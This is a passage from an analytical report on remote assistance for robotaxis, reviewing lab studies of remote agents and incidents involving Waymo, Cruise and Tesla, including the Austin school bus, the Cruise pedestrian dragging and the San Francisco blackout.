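There is no comparable number for remote assistance. *Introducing ROADS* left latency out of its experiment to test ways of guiding a vehicle without technical disturbances. It also argues that delay does less harm in remote assistance than in remote driving, because the vehicle handles its own speed and braking. This is reasonable for an answer like "the cones close the right lane", which will still be true half a second later, but doubtful for "turn now", which may no longer be correct.

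In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026), a simulated shuttle had to turn left at a busy junction but had lost the signal from the traffic light. The 37 participants, aged 20 to 55, watched the oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians on a screen and pressed a button when they saw a gap. Each did 24 trials, varying in camera position (one of three), whether there was fog, and whether boxes based on simulated sensor data were drawn around the relevant road users.

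Fog increased collisions and the boxes reduced them. With the boxes, people performed almost as well in fog as in clear weather, which replicated a result the team had published in 2025. Camera position did not significantly affect collisions, but people decided faster with a bird's-eye view than with a view from behind and above the vehicle.

The most worrying result is that participants did not take significantly longer to decide in fog, although they could see only 25 metres. An oncoming car at 40 km/h covers that distance in 2.3 seconds, so without the boxes they were partly guessing. With the boxes, they made safer decisions but took longer, perhaps because they now had traffic to look at. A company that rewards quick answers could therefore discourage agents from taking the extra second or two in which they would notice a car.

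These collisions are a measure of human error rather than of how often a service would crash, because the simulated shuttle turned when told to, whereas a robotaxi's ADS should refuse to turn into a car that it has detected. The experiment may also overstate the benefit of the boxes, because it did not test what happens if the sensors miss a cyclist. An agent who has learned to look for boxes might miss the cyclist too.

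Although the task counts as remote assistance, it has some of the time pressure of driving. With a delay of a quarter of a second in each direction, an oncoming car at 40 km/h would travel 5.6 metres between the capture of the image and the start of the turn. German law rules out time-critical interventions by remote staff. A simple way to avoid them is to have the agent approve the manoeuvre and let the ADS time it.

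Remote assistance can cope with poor video better than remote driving. *Introducing ROADS* cites a 2018 study in which sharper images took longer to arrive over mobile and wireless networks, so engineers have to trade detail against delay. A stationary car can wait another second for an image sharp enough to show a thin loading ramp, but a remote driver in moving traffic needs a recent image more than a sharp one.

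### One person and several vehicles

*Introducing ROADS* reports an experiment in which 23 people guided between one and four automated cars through roadworks on a simulated three-lane road. All the requests in a trial arrived together, and the participant had two minutes to get every car through. The cars steered and braked themselves along whatever path they received.

| Requests at once | Workload, on a 20-point scale | Deviation from the lane centre, all cars added up | Deviation per car |
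|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 211 | 117 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 336 | 134 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 407 | 125 |

*Both deviation columns set the result for one request at 100.*

Total deviation quadrupled when the number of requests rose from one to four, but mostly because there were four times as many cars. The path for each car became 17 to 34% less accurate. People also missed more requests and left cars waiting longer, and with four requests the waiting times varied widely between people. A company that staffs for its average agent would therefore sometimes overload its slower ones.

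The paper reports that participants were most satisfied with two requests at a time, and suggests that two may be ideal. This seems to be a misreading of the paper's scale, on which lower scores mean greater satisfaction. Participants were significantly less satisfied with two requests than with one. The experiment shows that people can manage several requests at once, but provides no evidence that they prefer to.

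Eye tracking showed that, with several requests open, participants spent about 30% of the time looking at the second car's camera feed and only a few per cent looking at the list of waiting requests. An urgent request that appears only in such a list could easily go unnoticed. One participant asked for a mode that switches to the most urgent car after a short warning.

Monitoring vehicles that have not requested help is a different job from responding to requests. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated vehicles in a suburb modelled on Coventry. They only had to spot vehicles that might need intervention and pass them to someone else. They did best with five to seven vehicles. With three, they tended to micromanage and hand over vehicles that needed no help.

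The paper's abstract says that people could handle temporary surges to nine vehicles without significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's summary says performance "dropped considerably". Both may be true, since a sizeable drop among 24 people can fall short of statistical significance. A company would be unwise to plan for nine vehicles on this evidence. The university also gives an average response time of 13 seconds, which covers noticing a problem but not solving it.

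Waymo's agents wait for requests, so this limit does not apply directly to them. If about 1,600 of its cars are driving at a time, watching them all at seven cars per person would take about 230 people, more than three times the number of agents Waymo had on duty in February. Continuous monitoring could catch driving mistakes that the ADS has missed, but it would require far more staff.

Researchers know least about switching between cars, which makes up much of an agent's shift. *Introducing ROADS* varied the number of requests but did not separately measure any drop in performance when an agent returns to a car after helping another. The *NAVI Research Poster* (2025), about robotaxi operators, reports that queues and people are each well studied but that no studies show how queues affect the people who serve them. Its pilot had two participants. Correa-Jullian and colleagues list task switching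 among the factors that make an operator's work more complex and expect it to depend heavily on the number of vehicles per operator.

People who both monitor and remotely drive vehicles also need to know when they can hand control back to the automation. *Introducing ROADS* describes a Swedish project in which 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and dealt with five events, two of which required a steering wheel and pedals. They wanted a view all round the truck and were unsure when the automation could take over again. If someone lets go of the wheel too soon, the truck has no driver, so the screen has to show clearly whether the person or the automation is in control.

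### The form of the question and trust in the answer

Depending on the interface, a remote agent may answer "yes", choose from several paths or draw one. *Introducing ROADS* compared three methods: picking one of the paths that the car proposed, placing points for it to follow, and drawing a path with the mouse. Picking a path was best on almost every measure. Its workload score was 6.1, compared with 8.0 for placing points and 9.7 for drawing. Participants rated its usability at 82 out of 100, compared with 65 for placing points and 58 for drawing. Drawing led to the most missed requests, and the gap was widest with four cars.

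One reason is the amount of work each method required. At the standard zoom, getting a car through the roadworks took at least three choices among proposed paths, seven sets of points or ten drawn paths. The better a car is at proposing paths, the more cars one agent can help, so the right number of vehicles per agent depends partly on the ADS.

The evidence on yes-or-no questions is more limited. In the 2023 experiment by Schrank and colleagues, giving clearance took 16 to 18 seconds less than choosing a route or setting waypoints. But participants gave each form of answer in a different scene, and a puddle may be easier to judge than a blocked lane. To separate the effect of the scene from that of the answer form, researchers would have to test several forms of answer in the same scene.

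Specialists tend to favour combining several kinds of remote help. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) had eight experts compare six ways of helping a vehicle. The paper recommended a system in which the operator can choose between proposed paths, correct what the vehicle has perceived, or share control with it. In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) designed a menu of commands such as "Bypass from Left" and tested its usability with 14 experienced remote operators. The menu changes with the reason for the stop, so it relies on the vehicle usually recognising that reason. If the vehicle mistakes a fallen branch for a queue of traffic, the command the operator needs may not be on the menu.

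Proposals from the vehicle save work but encourage over-trust, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestions without checking them. None of these experiments shows how serious this problem is for remote assistance. *Introducing ROADS* did not test the most dangerous failure of its best-performing method, having no good path among the proposals, because the car always offered at least one. The workplace that Schrank and colleagues tested in 2023 also suggested an action with each request, and they did not report a trial with a bad suggestion.

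Research on remote driving has much the same gap. In *Advice Provision in Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Trabelsi, Shabat and colleagues (2023) gave remote drivers automated advice on overtaking a slow vehicle and passing a traffic light. The advice reduced their mental load and improved their driving in simulation. These results support giving remote drivers advice that is usually right, but people have less reason to check advice as it becomes more reliable.

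This uncertainty affects the argument that the agent and the ADS check each other in robotaxi services. If the agent approves a path because the ADS proposed it, and the ADS drives it because the agent approved it, neither has checked the path independently.

### How far the results apply to working agents

The participants were mostly young and new to the job. Their average age was 24 in *Introducing ROADS* and 26 in the 2023 German study, and many were recruited from universities. Sessions lasted between 80 minutes and two and a half hours, including breaks and questionnaires, while some company shifts last nine or twelve hours. Problems were also frequent. In the German trials with a memory task, the shuttle requested help after 25 seconds, so participants never had to stay alert through a long quiet period at night.

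Small samples also make it hard to rule out an effect. *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which tested virtual reality headsets, found no sign that people who had taken part before performed differently, but reports that its tests had at most a 20% chance of detecting such an effect. Rare mistakes are even harder to detect. The 23 people in *Introducing ROADS* handled 690 requests in total. A mistake that people make once in 1,000 requests had about an even chance of never appearing in that study, but it would happen about ten times a day in a fleet that sends 10,000 requests daily.

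None of these experiments used a robotaxi company's own interface, which working agents use every day. The laboratory times and collision rates therefore should not be used directly in a staffing plan or a safety case.

The comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers. In the German experiments and *Introducing ROADS*, every participant tried every condition, so a slow or careless person affected the results for all of them. Some effects also don't depend on experience, since fog hides an oncoming car from professionals and students alike. Several of the shortcuts make the results too favourable, because the volunteers were rested, expected a problem and, in most of the assistance trials, had just practised the same scene. They still lost accuracy when three cars requested help at once, and a tired agent near the end of a shift may well lose more. The volunteers'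 inexperience made the results less favourable, probably most of all for speed.

Companies could settle much of this themselves by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into an agent's ordinary requests, without any car acting on the reply. In some of these scenes, the proposed path would be wrong. Over a few weeks, the results would show how often agents approve a bad path, and whether they do so more often late in a shift or when the queue is long.

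## Incidents between a single vehicle and its remote support

A small number of crashes and traffic violations on public roads show how remote agents and remote drivers have dealt with vehicles in trouble. Most of the evidence comes through two American agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents independently and makes recommendations that it cannot enforce. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and collects crash reports, which the companies write themselves.

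### The school bus in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children. It flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms from the driver's side. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what followed, based on video:

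1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The ADS sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, using the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

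Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, and five of them had human drivers.

The NTSB called this account preliminary when it published it in March 2026, and had not determined the probable cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing. According to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026), the agency is also investigating an incident on 25 March in which a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so the findings may not appear before 2027.

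The ADS had stopped the car and identified a possible school bus. The agent's answer was wrong, but the NTSB has not explained why. It has not published the images the agent saw or said how long the agent took to reply. Cars in the westbound lane drove between the bus and the Waymo car and may have briefly hidden the stop arms. Flashing lights can look unlit at a quick glance. The agent may also have seen other drivers pass the bus and concluded that it was not loading.

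The question was a poor one because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could mean that it was not a school bus or that its signals were not active. An agent who recognised the bus but could not make out its lights also needed a way to say so, and the NTSB does not mention whether the screen offered one.

In this case, answering "no" let the car go. An agent who answers "no" when in doubt keeps the car where it is if the question is "May the car use this lane?", but would have sent the Waymo car past the children. Engineers could avoid this by wording every question so that the answer an agent gives when in doubt keeps the car stopped.

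### Why the car accepted the answer

Waymo says its ADS can reject an agent's advice, yet this car acted on a false answer about a bus in plain view. The company has not explained how the ADS weighed the reply, but the street layout suggests one reason the car acted on it. The bus was on the far side of the road and the car's own lane was clear, so a check for obstacles would have found no reason to stop. Driving on was dangerous because a child might cross. The bus's lights and stop arms warned of this, and the ADS had asked the agent about those signals.

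However, the ADS had stopped, presumably because it had some evidence that the bus might be loading. If its software then treated the agent's "No" as final, it discarded that evidence. A safer design would keep the car stopped when the agent's answer conflicts with what the ADS has detected, and send the question to a second agent. The wait would be short, because a bus that is loading children soon moves on.

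The agent's answer may have been only part of the cause. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 earlier cases that school year. Waymo, which recalled its software in December 2025, said a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then proceeding. The car in January did the same. The order of events makes the agent's "No" the most likely trigger, but only the car's logs could show whether it would have stayed stopped without a reply.

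Shepardson also writes that the passing cars prompted the ADS to send its question. That is plausible, since traffic flowing past a bus is weak evidence that the bus is not loading. But the NTSB gives only the order of events. If the ADS and the agent both relied on the behavior of drivers who were breaking the law, the agent's answer was not an independent check.

The ADS could still have corrected the mistake as the car drove off, because the car was getting closer to the bus and the stop arms remained out. An agent's answer should no longer apply if the car detects a stop arm after it starts moving, and the car should stop again if it has not yet reached the bus.

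### The dragging in San Francisco

Outsiders know far more about the crash that led Cruise to ground its fleet. Cruise (2024) released two investigations of it in a filing with California's utilities commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash. Koopman (2024) merged the timelines from both investigations in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

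On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a street against the signal and stopped in front of a human-driven Nissan. An empty Cruise robotaxi was driving in the next lane. The times below count from when the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, at the last moment when braking could have avoided her |
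| −0.25 s | The ADS sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the ADS registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again with her underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote agents connect, by Koopman's reconstruction |
| 5.8 s | The wheel sensors disagree, and the ADS begins to stop the car |
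| 8.8 s | The robotaxi comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

The robotaxi stood still for a twentieth of a second. The ADS had registered a side impact, so its response was to pull over to the outermost lane. If it had registered a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the ADS started driving again to find a better place to stop.

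The ADS tried to reach a minimal risk condition while its process model had the woman in the wrong place. Better feedback was available from a left-side camera, which showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and from one wheel, which spun because her body resisted the car's motion. The ADS briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so this was largely the kind of accident Leveson describes, in which the parts work but the system is still unsafe.

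#### What the remote agents saw

Cruise's remote agents were contractors in Arizona. Within seconds of the impact, the car sent them a three-second clip of the collision. In Koopman's reconstruction, they then connected to the car's slightly delayed video and sound while it was still dragging the pedestrian. According to notes that a Cruise employee took in interviews on 10 and 12 October, one agent saw her land on the bonnet and said that "you could see and hear the bumps", and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

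This evidence is limited. Quinn Emanuel's investigators never spoke to the two agents because one declined an interview and the other did not respond. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw.

It is unclear whether anyone was connected to the car during the dragging. Cruise's chief operating officer told colleagues the next morning that the car had moved before remote assistance connected, according to a message quoted in Luu's notes on the investigation. But an engineer discovered the movement in data from the first remote session. The two accounts would be consistent if that data included the seconds before an agent joined.

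#### Whether they could have stopped the car

In practice, the agents could not have prevented the dragging. The car moved off 0.05 seconds after it stopped, too soon for any person to react, and came to rest seven seconds later. Volunteers in the German experiments took about seven seconds just to accept a request they were expecting. An agent who connected five seconds after the impact had less than four seconds to understand the scene, decide what to do and send a command. The ADS began to stop the car by itself one second into that period.

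If the wheel sensors had not triggered a stop, a remote agent who reacted quickly might have been able to help. Cruise's software allowed the car to travel up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop. At 7.7 mph, the highest speed it reached, the car would have taken at least another seven seconds to cover the remaining 80 feet. A remote command to stop during that time could have shortened the dragging, though it would have been a desperate way to protect someone under a car.

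The more basic fault was that the ADS did not ask for permission to move. It sent the agents a clip showing that a collision had happened, then continued without waiting for a reply. The control structure did not require approval from outside the car, the one control action that could have protected the pedestrian at that point. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed an agent's approval before it moved again, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* concludes that waiting for approval could have avoided the dragging entirely.

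Blocking a lane for a minute while a car waits after a crash does much less harm than driving over someone, and collisions with people are rare. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded cars, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have shaped the design.

Even if asked, the agent might have approved the movement. About 20 minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team classified it as a minor collision based on information from remote assistance. An agent who thought the collision was minor could easily have let the car pull over. Asking the agent only whether the car may move is therefore not enough. Koopman's condition is that the car must not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who may be under the car.

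Cruise's own staff briefly thought remote assistance had enabled the pullover. Notes for a meeting with NHTSA the next morning contain a draft explanation that the manoeuvre was permissible because remote assistance had characterised the crash as a "minor collision". Exponent's timeline rules this out, because the ADS chose the manoeuvre itself before any agent could have characterised the crash.

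### How Cruise's managers and regulators lost track of the dragging

Once the car had stopped, the remote agents also had to get help and tell the company what had happened. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors contacted the city's emergency dispatchers, though a bystander did so within two minutes. The agents' communication with first responders did work. When firefighters and police arrived, they spoke to the agents through the car and told them several times to keep it still.

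The people at the company who knew most about the crash were contractors, and their information was slow to reach others. Three minutes after the crash, the car sent a longer video, which showed 14 seconds of the collision and ended before the dragging. Managers worked from this video that night. Shortly after 10 p.m., a contractor at the scene found blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the robotaxi and took more than 100 photographs and videos. He was told to bring his phone to a Cruise facility instead of posting the files in the usual channel, and the files entered the incident database only at 2:23 a.m.

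By then, the complete 45-second video had been ready for nine minutes, but the system did not notify staff until it had processed the rest of the car's data, at 6:28 a.m. An engineer who had looked through the remote assistance data had already told colleagues at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash, that the car had driven on with the woman apparently underneath. Until 10 October, nobody at Cruise seems to have asked the remote agents what they had seen.

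Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but one employee said staff abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive". More than 200 people joined an online "war room", where the discussion soon centred on news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. Managers wanted to correct those stories and had a video that seemed to clear the company. At 12:53 a.m. they issued a statement that left out the dragging, which they did not yet know about. The press team also told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, and kept saying so for hours after senior managers learned otherwise.

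From the morning of 3 October, Cruise failed to disclose the dragging adequately. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed its regulators. NHTSA had asked in advance how the car behaved after the impact and whether the ADS or a remote agent could tell that someone was trapped. In a preparatory meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the movement the "biggest issue candidly", but the team planned to play the full video and wait for questions. The engineer's home internet connection kept failing, so NHTSA's staff did not see the video properly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging in words.

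Much the same happened in the meetings with the mayor's office and the Department of Motor Vehicles. The video played smoothly only in the meeting with San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, where officials noticed the dragging and asked about it. NHTSA received the full video that afternoon. About an hour later, Cruise filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the form required "post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the report, and the deputy general counsel, who did know, approved it. The follow-up report, which NHTSA requires within ten days of a crash, also left it out.

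Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm was working for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at General Motors. Koopman recommends reading both investigations as the most favourable picture the company could present, so the finding about intent deserves some caution. The times and messages are more reliable, since many of them embarrass the client.

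The lost information affected safety as well as trust. On the afternoon of 3 October, engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until the cars could better detect pedestrians underneath them or outside the area right next to them. The chief executive and chief operating officer refused, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event. If regulators had known about the dragging, they could have challenged that decision the same day. Cruise's driverless cars stayed on California's roads for another three weeks, until the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits on 24 October.

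### A different order of events in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving at 17 mph past a queue of stopped cars near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of one of the stopped cars and hurried into the road between two vehicles. The Waymo car braked and hit her with its front right corner. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb. Shepardson reports that Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact.

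According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. An agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. This account is also preliminary.

| | Cruise, San Francisco | Waymo, Santa Monica |
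|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 18.6 mph | Under 6 mph, according to Waymo |
| Where the pedestrian was afterwards | Under the car | On the kerb |
| Car's next movement | After 0.05 seconds | After an agent had called 911 |
| Who initiated that movement | The ADS | A remote agent |
| Who alerted emergency services | A bystander | A remote agent |

The Waymo car in Santa Monica and the Cruise car in San Francisco both stopped and then pulled over, but only the Waymo car stayed stopped long enough for a person to look at the scene first. Koopman had recommended that sequence after the Cruise crash, and in Santa Monica it blocked one lane for a short time.

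The comparison somewhat favors Waymo because its agent had a much easier case. The girl had walked away in daylight, so there was little doubt about where she was. The NTSB does not give the times of the emergency call and the instruction to move, describe what the agent checked in between, or explain why the car stayed where it was. Waymo's software may hold the car after any collision with a person until an agent approves a movement, or the car may have stayed only because of something particular to this crash. In the second case, a Waymo car that misclassified a collision, as Cruise's did, could still move off by itself.

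### A red light in San Francisco

Another case often cited in arguments about remote assistance occurred in San Francisco in January 2024, when a Waymo car started into a junction against a red light, supposedly because a remote agent had wrongly told it to go. NHTSA's *Report 30270-6981* (2024), which Waymo wrote, confirms the movement but does not mention a remote agent.

According to Waymo, the car was waiting at the junction with a passenger on board when it began to move on a red light. It detected a moped coming from the side and braked to a stop. The rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the car without touching it. Waymo reported no injuries, and filed the report because its passenger thought the moped might have been damaged.

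The agent's role therefore remains unconfirmed. If the attribution is right, the case resembles the one in Austin, in that the ADS accepted a false answer about what a signal meant and then reacted correctly to a physical object in its way. Its reaction prevented a collision, but a rider still ended up on the ground, so a check that catches only physical conflicts can come too late to protect other road users.

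### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

Tesla, which allows remote driving as well as remote assistance, has reported to NHTSA three crashes that happened while a remote driver had control. The other cases concern remote assistance.

| Date and place | Why the car needed help | What the remote driver hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The ADS would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
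| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation | A barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

The July crash caused a minor injury, according to the narrative Electrek reproduced, and the other two caused only damage. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that both Austin crashes occurred with a safety monitor and no passengers on board.

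The fault in the control loop is easier to locate in these cases, because the ADS had stopped and a person then steered the car into an object. The Houston driver probably could not have seen the stump on any screen. A fence and a barricade are easier to see, so the cause in Austin may have been a narrow camera view, delay, or misjudgement. Tesla does not say in its narratives which it was, or whether the ADS could still brake for an obstacle while the remote driver had control. Either the ADS could brake and failed to do so for two large objects, or the remote driver had no backup except the safety monitor, who did not prevent either crash.

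All three crashes happened at speeds within the 10 mph limit that Tesla described to Senator Markey. The limit kept the damage small.

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) counts 22 crashes that Tesla had reported with its ADS, so remote drivers were in control in about one in seven. They almost certainly drove a far smaller share of the miles, so remote driving looks much riskier per mile than the ADS. However, remote drivers take over only in awkward places that the ADS has already failed to handle. Tesla does not disclose how often they take over, so a crash rate per intervention cannot be calculated.

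Electrek also writes that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision. This is true, but it doesn't show how often remote interventions fail, because an intervention that went well would not have led to a crash report.

### What the case reports leave out

Whether a case becomes public often depends on luck. Koopman thinks most reports of robotaxis passing school buses come from Austin mainly because the school buses there carry cameras that record passing vehicles. The moped rider's fall entered the federal record because a passenger mentioned possible damage. Tesla withheld the narratives in its crash reports as confidential until May 2026, so for ten months nobody outside the company could tell that a person had steered the car into the fence.

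The fields in a crash report may not identify a remote driver even when the company describes one. In NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), about the barricade crash, Tesla wrote that a teleoperator had taken over, but entered "None" as the type of driver and listed the ADS as engaged. Tesla first used the category for remote operators in the Houston report, so a search of the database by that field would find only one of the three crashes.

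Some crashes may fall outside the reporting rules. Quinn Emanuel quotes NHTSA's order as requiring companies to report a crash if the ADS was in use within 30 seconds of it. If a remote driver takes over and hits a post a minute later, the company might conclude that it does not have to report the crash.

Even a complete list of failures would not give an error rate. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week. If they sent one request every 50 miles, the figure assumed earlier for illustration, agents would receive more than 80,000 requests a week. At that volume, a rate of one harmful answer in 10,000 would produce about eight a week, while one in a million would produce about one every three months. A single confirmed wrong answer in Austin is compatible with either rate, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

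The reports contain even less information about how often support prevents harm. If the agent in Michigan had answered "Yes", the Waymo car would presumably have waited for the bus to leave, and no one, including the NTSB, would have written about it. To count such successes, a company would have to take requests that an agent answered correctly and simulate what the car would have done with no answer or the wrong one. Waymo logs every interaction between its agents and its cars, so it has much of the data it would need.

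## Incidents involving whole fleets and emergency services

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, some in the way of fire crews, an ambulance and buses. The cars were waiting for answers from remote agents, which came late. Neither Waymo nor the city blames a wrong answer from an agent.

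At a conference of the California Public Utilities Commission on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the commission some figures in a written response. The city replied in February with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also written on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments.

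### The power cut from both sides

| Time | Waymo's account | The city's records, from SFMTA |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First dark traffic lights; the cars cope | |
| 2:20 pm | | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power | Dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline |
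| About 5 pm | Requests to remote agents rise far above normal, and replies slow down | |
| 5:14 pm | | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:28 pm | | First hotline call about that car |
| 5:32 pm | | Fire crews leave for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 pm | | Dispatchers call about a Waymo car that fully blocks Grant Avenue |
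| 5:53 pm | | A dispatcher is still on hold about the car on Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the withdrawal of its cars | Second call about the ambulance, to ask when a crew will come |
| 6 to 8 pm | | Reports of robotaxi incidents peak |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city does not say what happened to the patient.

Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. The car at the substation may have stopped because of the fire or the fire engines, so it does not necessarily contradict this. But it obstructed an emergency crew more than two and a half hours before the requests surged, so the surge cannot explain every blocked street that day.

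Waymo also has not explained why the trouble began only at about 5 p.m., when some traffic lights had already been out since noon. The sun set a few minutes before five, and an unlit junction may be harder to judge at night. Evening traffic may also have contributed, or more traffic lights may have gone out by then.

Reports peaked after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Suspending the service ends new bookings, but the cars remain on the street, and each has to park or drive to a depot, possibly through more dark junctions. Waymo wrote in its first account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that it told cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. That was probably better than sending them all back at once.

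Waymo mentions only in a footnote that the power cut also hit its own facilities, and it doesn't name them or describe the damage. If they included depots, Waymo had fewer working chargers and possibly fewer places to send cars while its remote agents were falling behind. An emergency plan that treats a depot failure and a surge in requests as independent events would underestimate the chance of both happening at once.

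### What the stoppage figures measure

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports about 1,000 Waymo cars in the whole city. The 829 cars logged 1,593 stoppage events, an average of about two each. A stoppage event is a stop of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In its summary of a city hearing on the blackout, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) mistakenly reported these events as "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis".

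The figure is hard to interpret. Waymo points out that it may include stops for ordinary reasons, such as a congested merge, and that only an expert review of each case could establish whether the car needed help. The company did not say how many stoppage events it logs on a normal Saturday, so it is unclear how many the blackout caused. The figure also excludes waits of less than two minutes, though several in a row can block a junction too.

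The 1,593 stops of at least two minutes add up to at least 53 hours, and the true total could be several times higher. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted and whether the cars had passengers. Waymo gave no durations in its answer and described only its general procedures for passengers. Under these, passengers should stay seated with their belts fastened, though they may get out if they choose, and rider support calls to check on them.

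Waymo stressed that over 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. This figure does not measure how long the stops lasted or whether they caused harm. A car that blocked a street for 40 minutes and then drove off would count among the 96%. SFCTA counted at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve the car, though some of those cars had already parked out of the way.

The city counted incidents differently, using emergency calls, calls to its 311 information line, and reports from fire officers and transit operators. Its staff found 42 separate incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. About a quarter of the 42 involved several robotaxis at once. In seven, a Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA says that the true numbers are much higher because staff have more urgent work in an emergency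 than reporting problems with robotaxis. That is very likely, but it is also a reason not to put much weight on the exact figures.

Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars by hand, while the city found at least four incidents in which they had moved stuck robotaxis. The numbers are small, and the definitions may differ. But if the city is right, Waymo may not have known who had moved some of its cars.

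The city could resolve more of this if it had the detailed stoppage records that Waymo files with the commission but treats as confidential. SFMTA wants the records because a citywide total does not show where cars stopped in relation to fire stations, hospitals and bus routes, or whether a depot is too close to something the city needs in a disaster.

### Why the cars waited

Waymo designed its ADS to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. On 20 December its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Sometimes the ADS also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that the car may go. On a normal day an agent answers soon, and traffic behind the car is barely delayed.

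The car stays where it is while it waits for the answer. So when agents fell behind, the lack of a reply had the same effect as an order to stay, even though many of the cars could probably have crossed safely. In STPA terms, the missing control action was the agent's "yes", and the hazard was a car that blocked a junction. The stationary cars also added to the congestion around them, which prolonged the delay to some degree.

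This could happen without any part failing. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. With a few dozen cars, a request at every doubtful junction adds little work for remote staff. Waymo kept the checks as its fleet grew to about 1,000 cars in one city, and only afterwards began "refining them to match our current scale".

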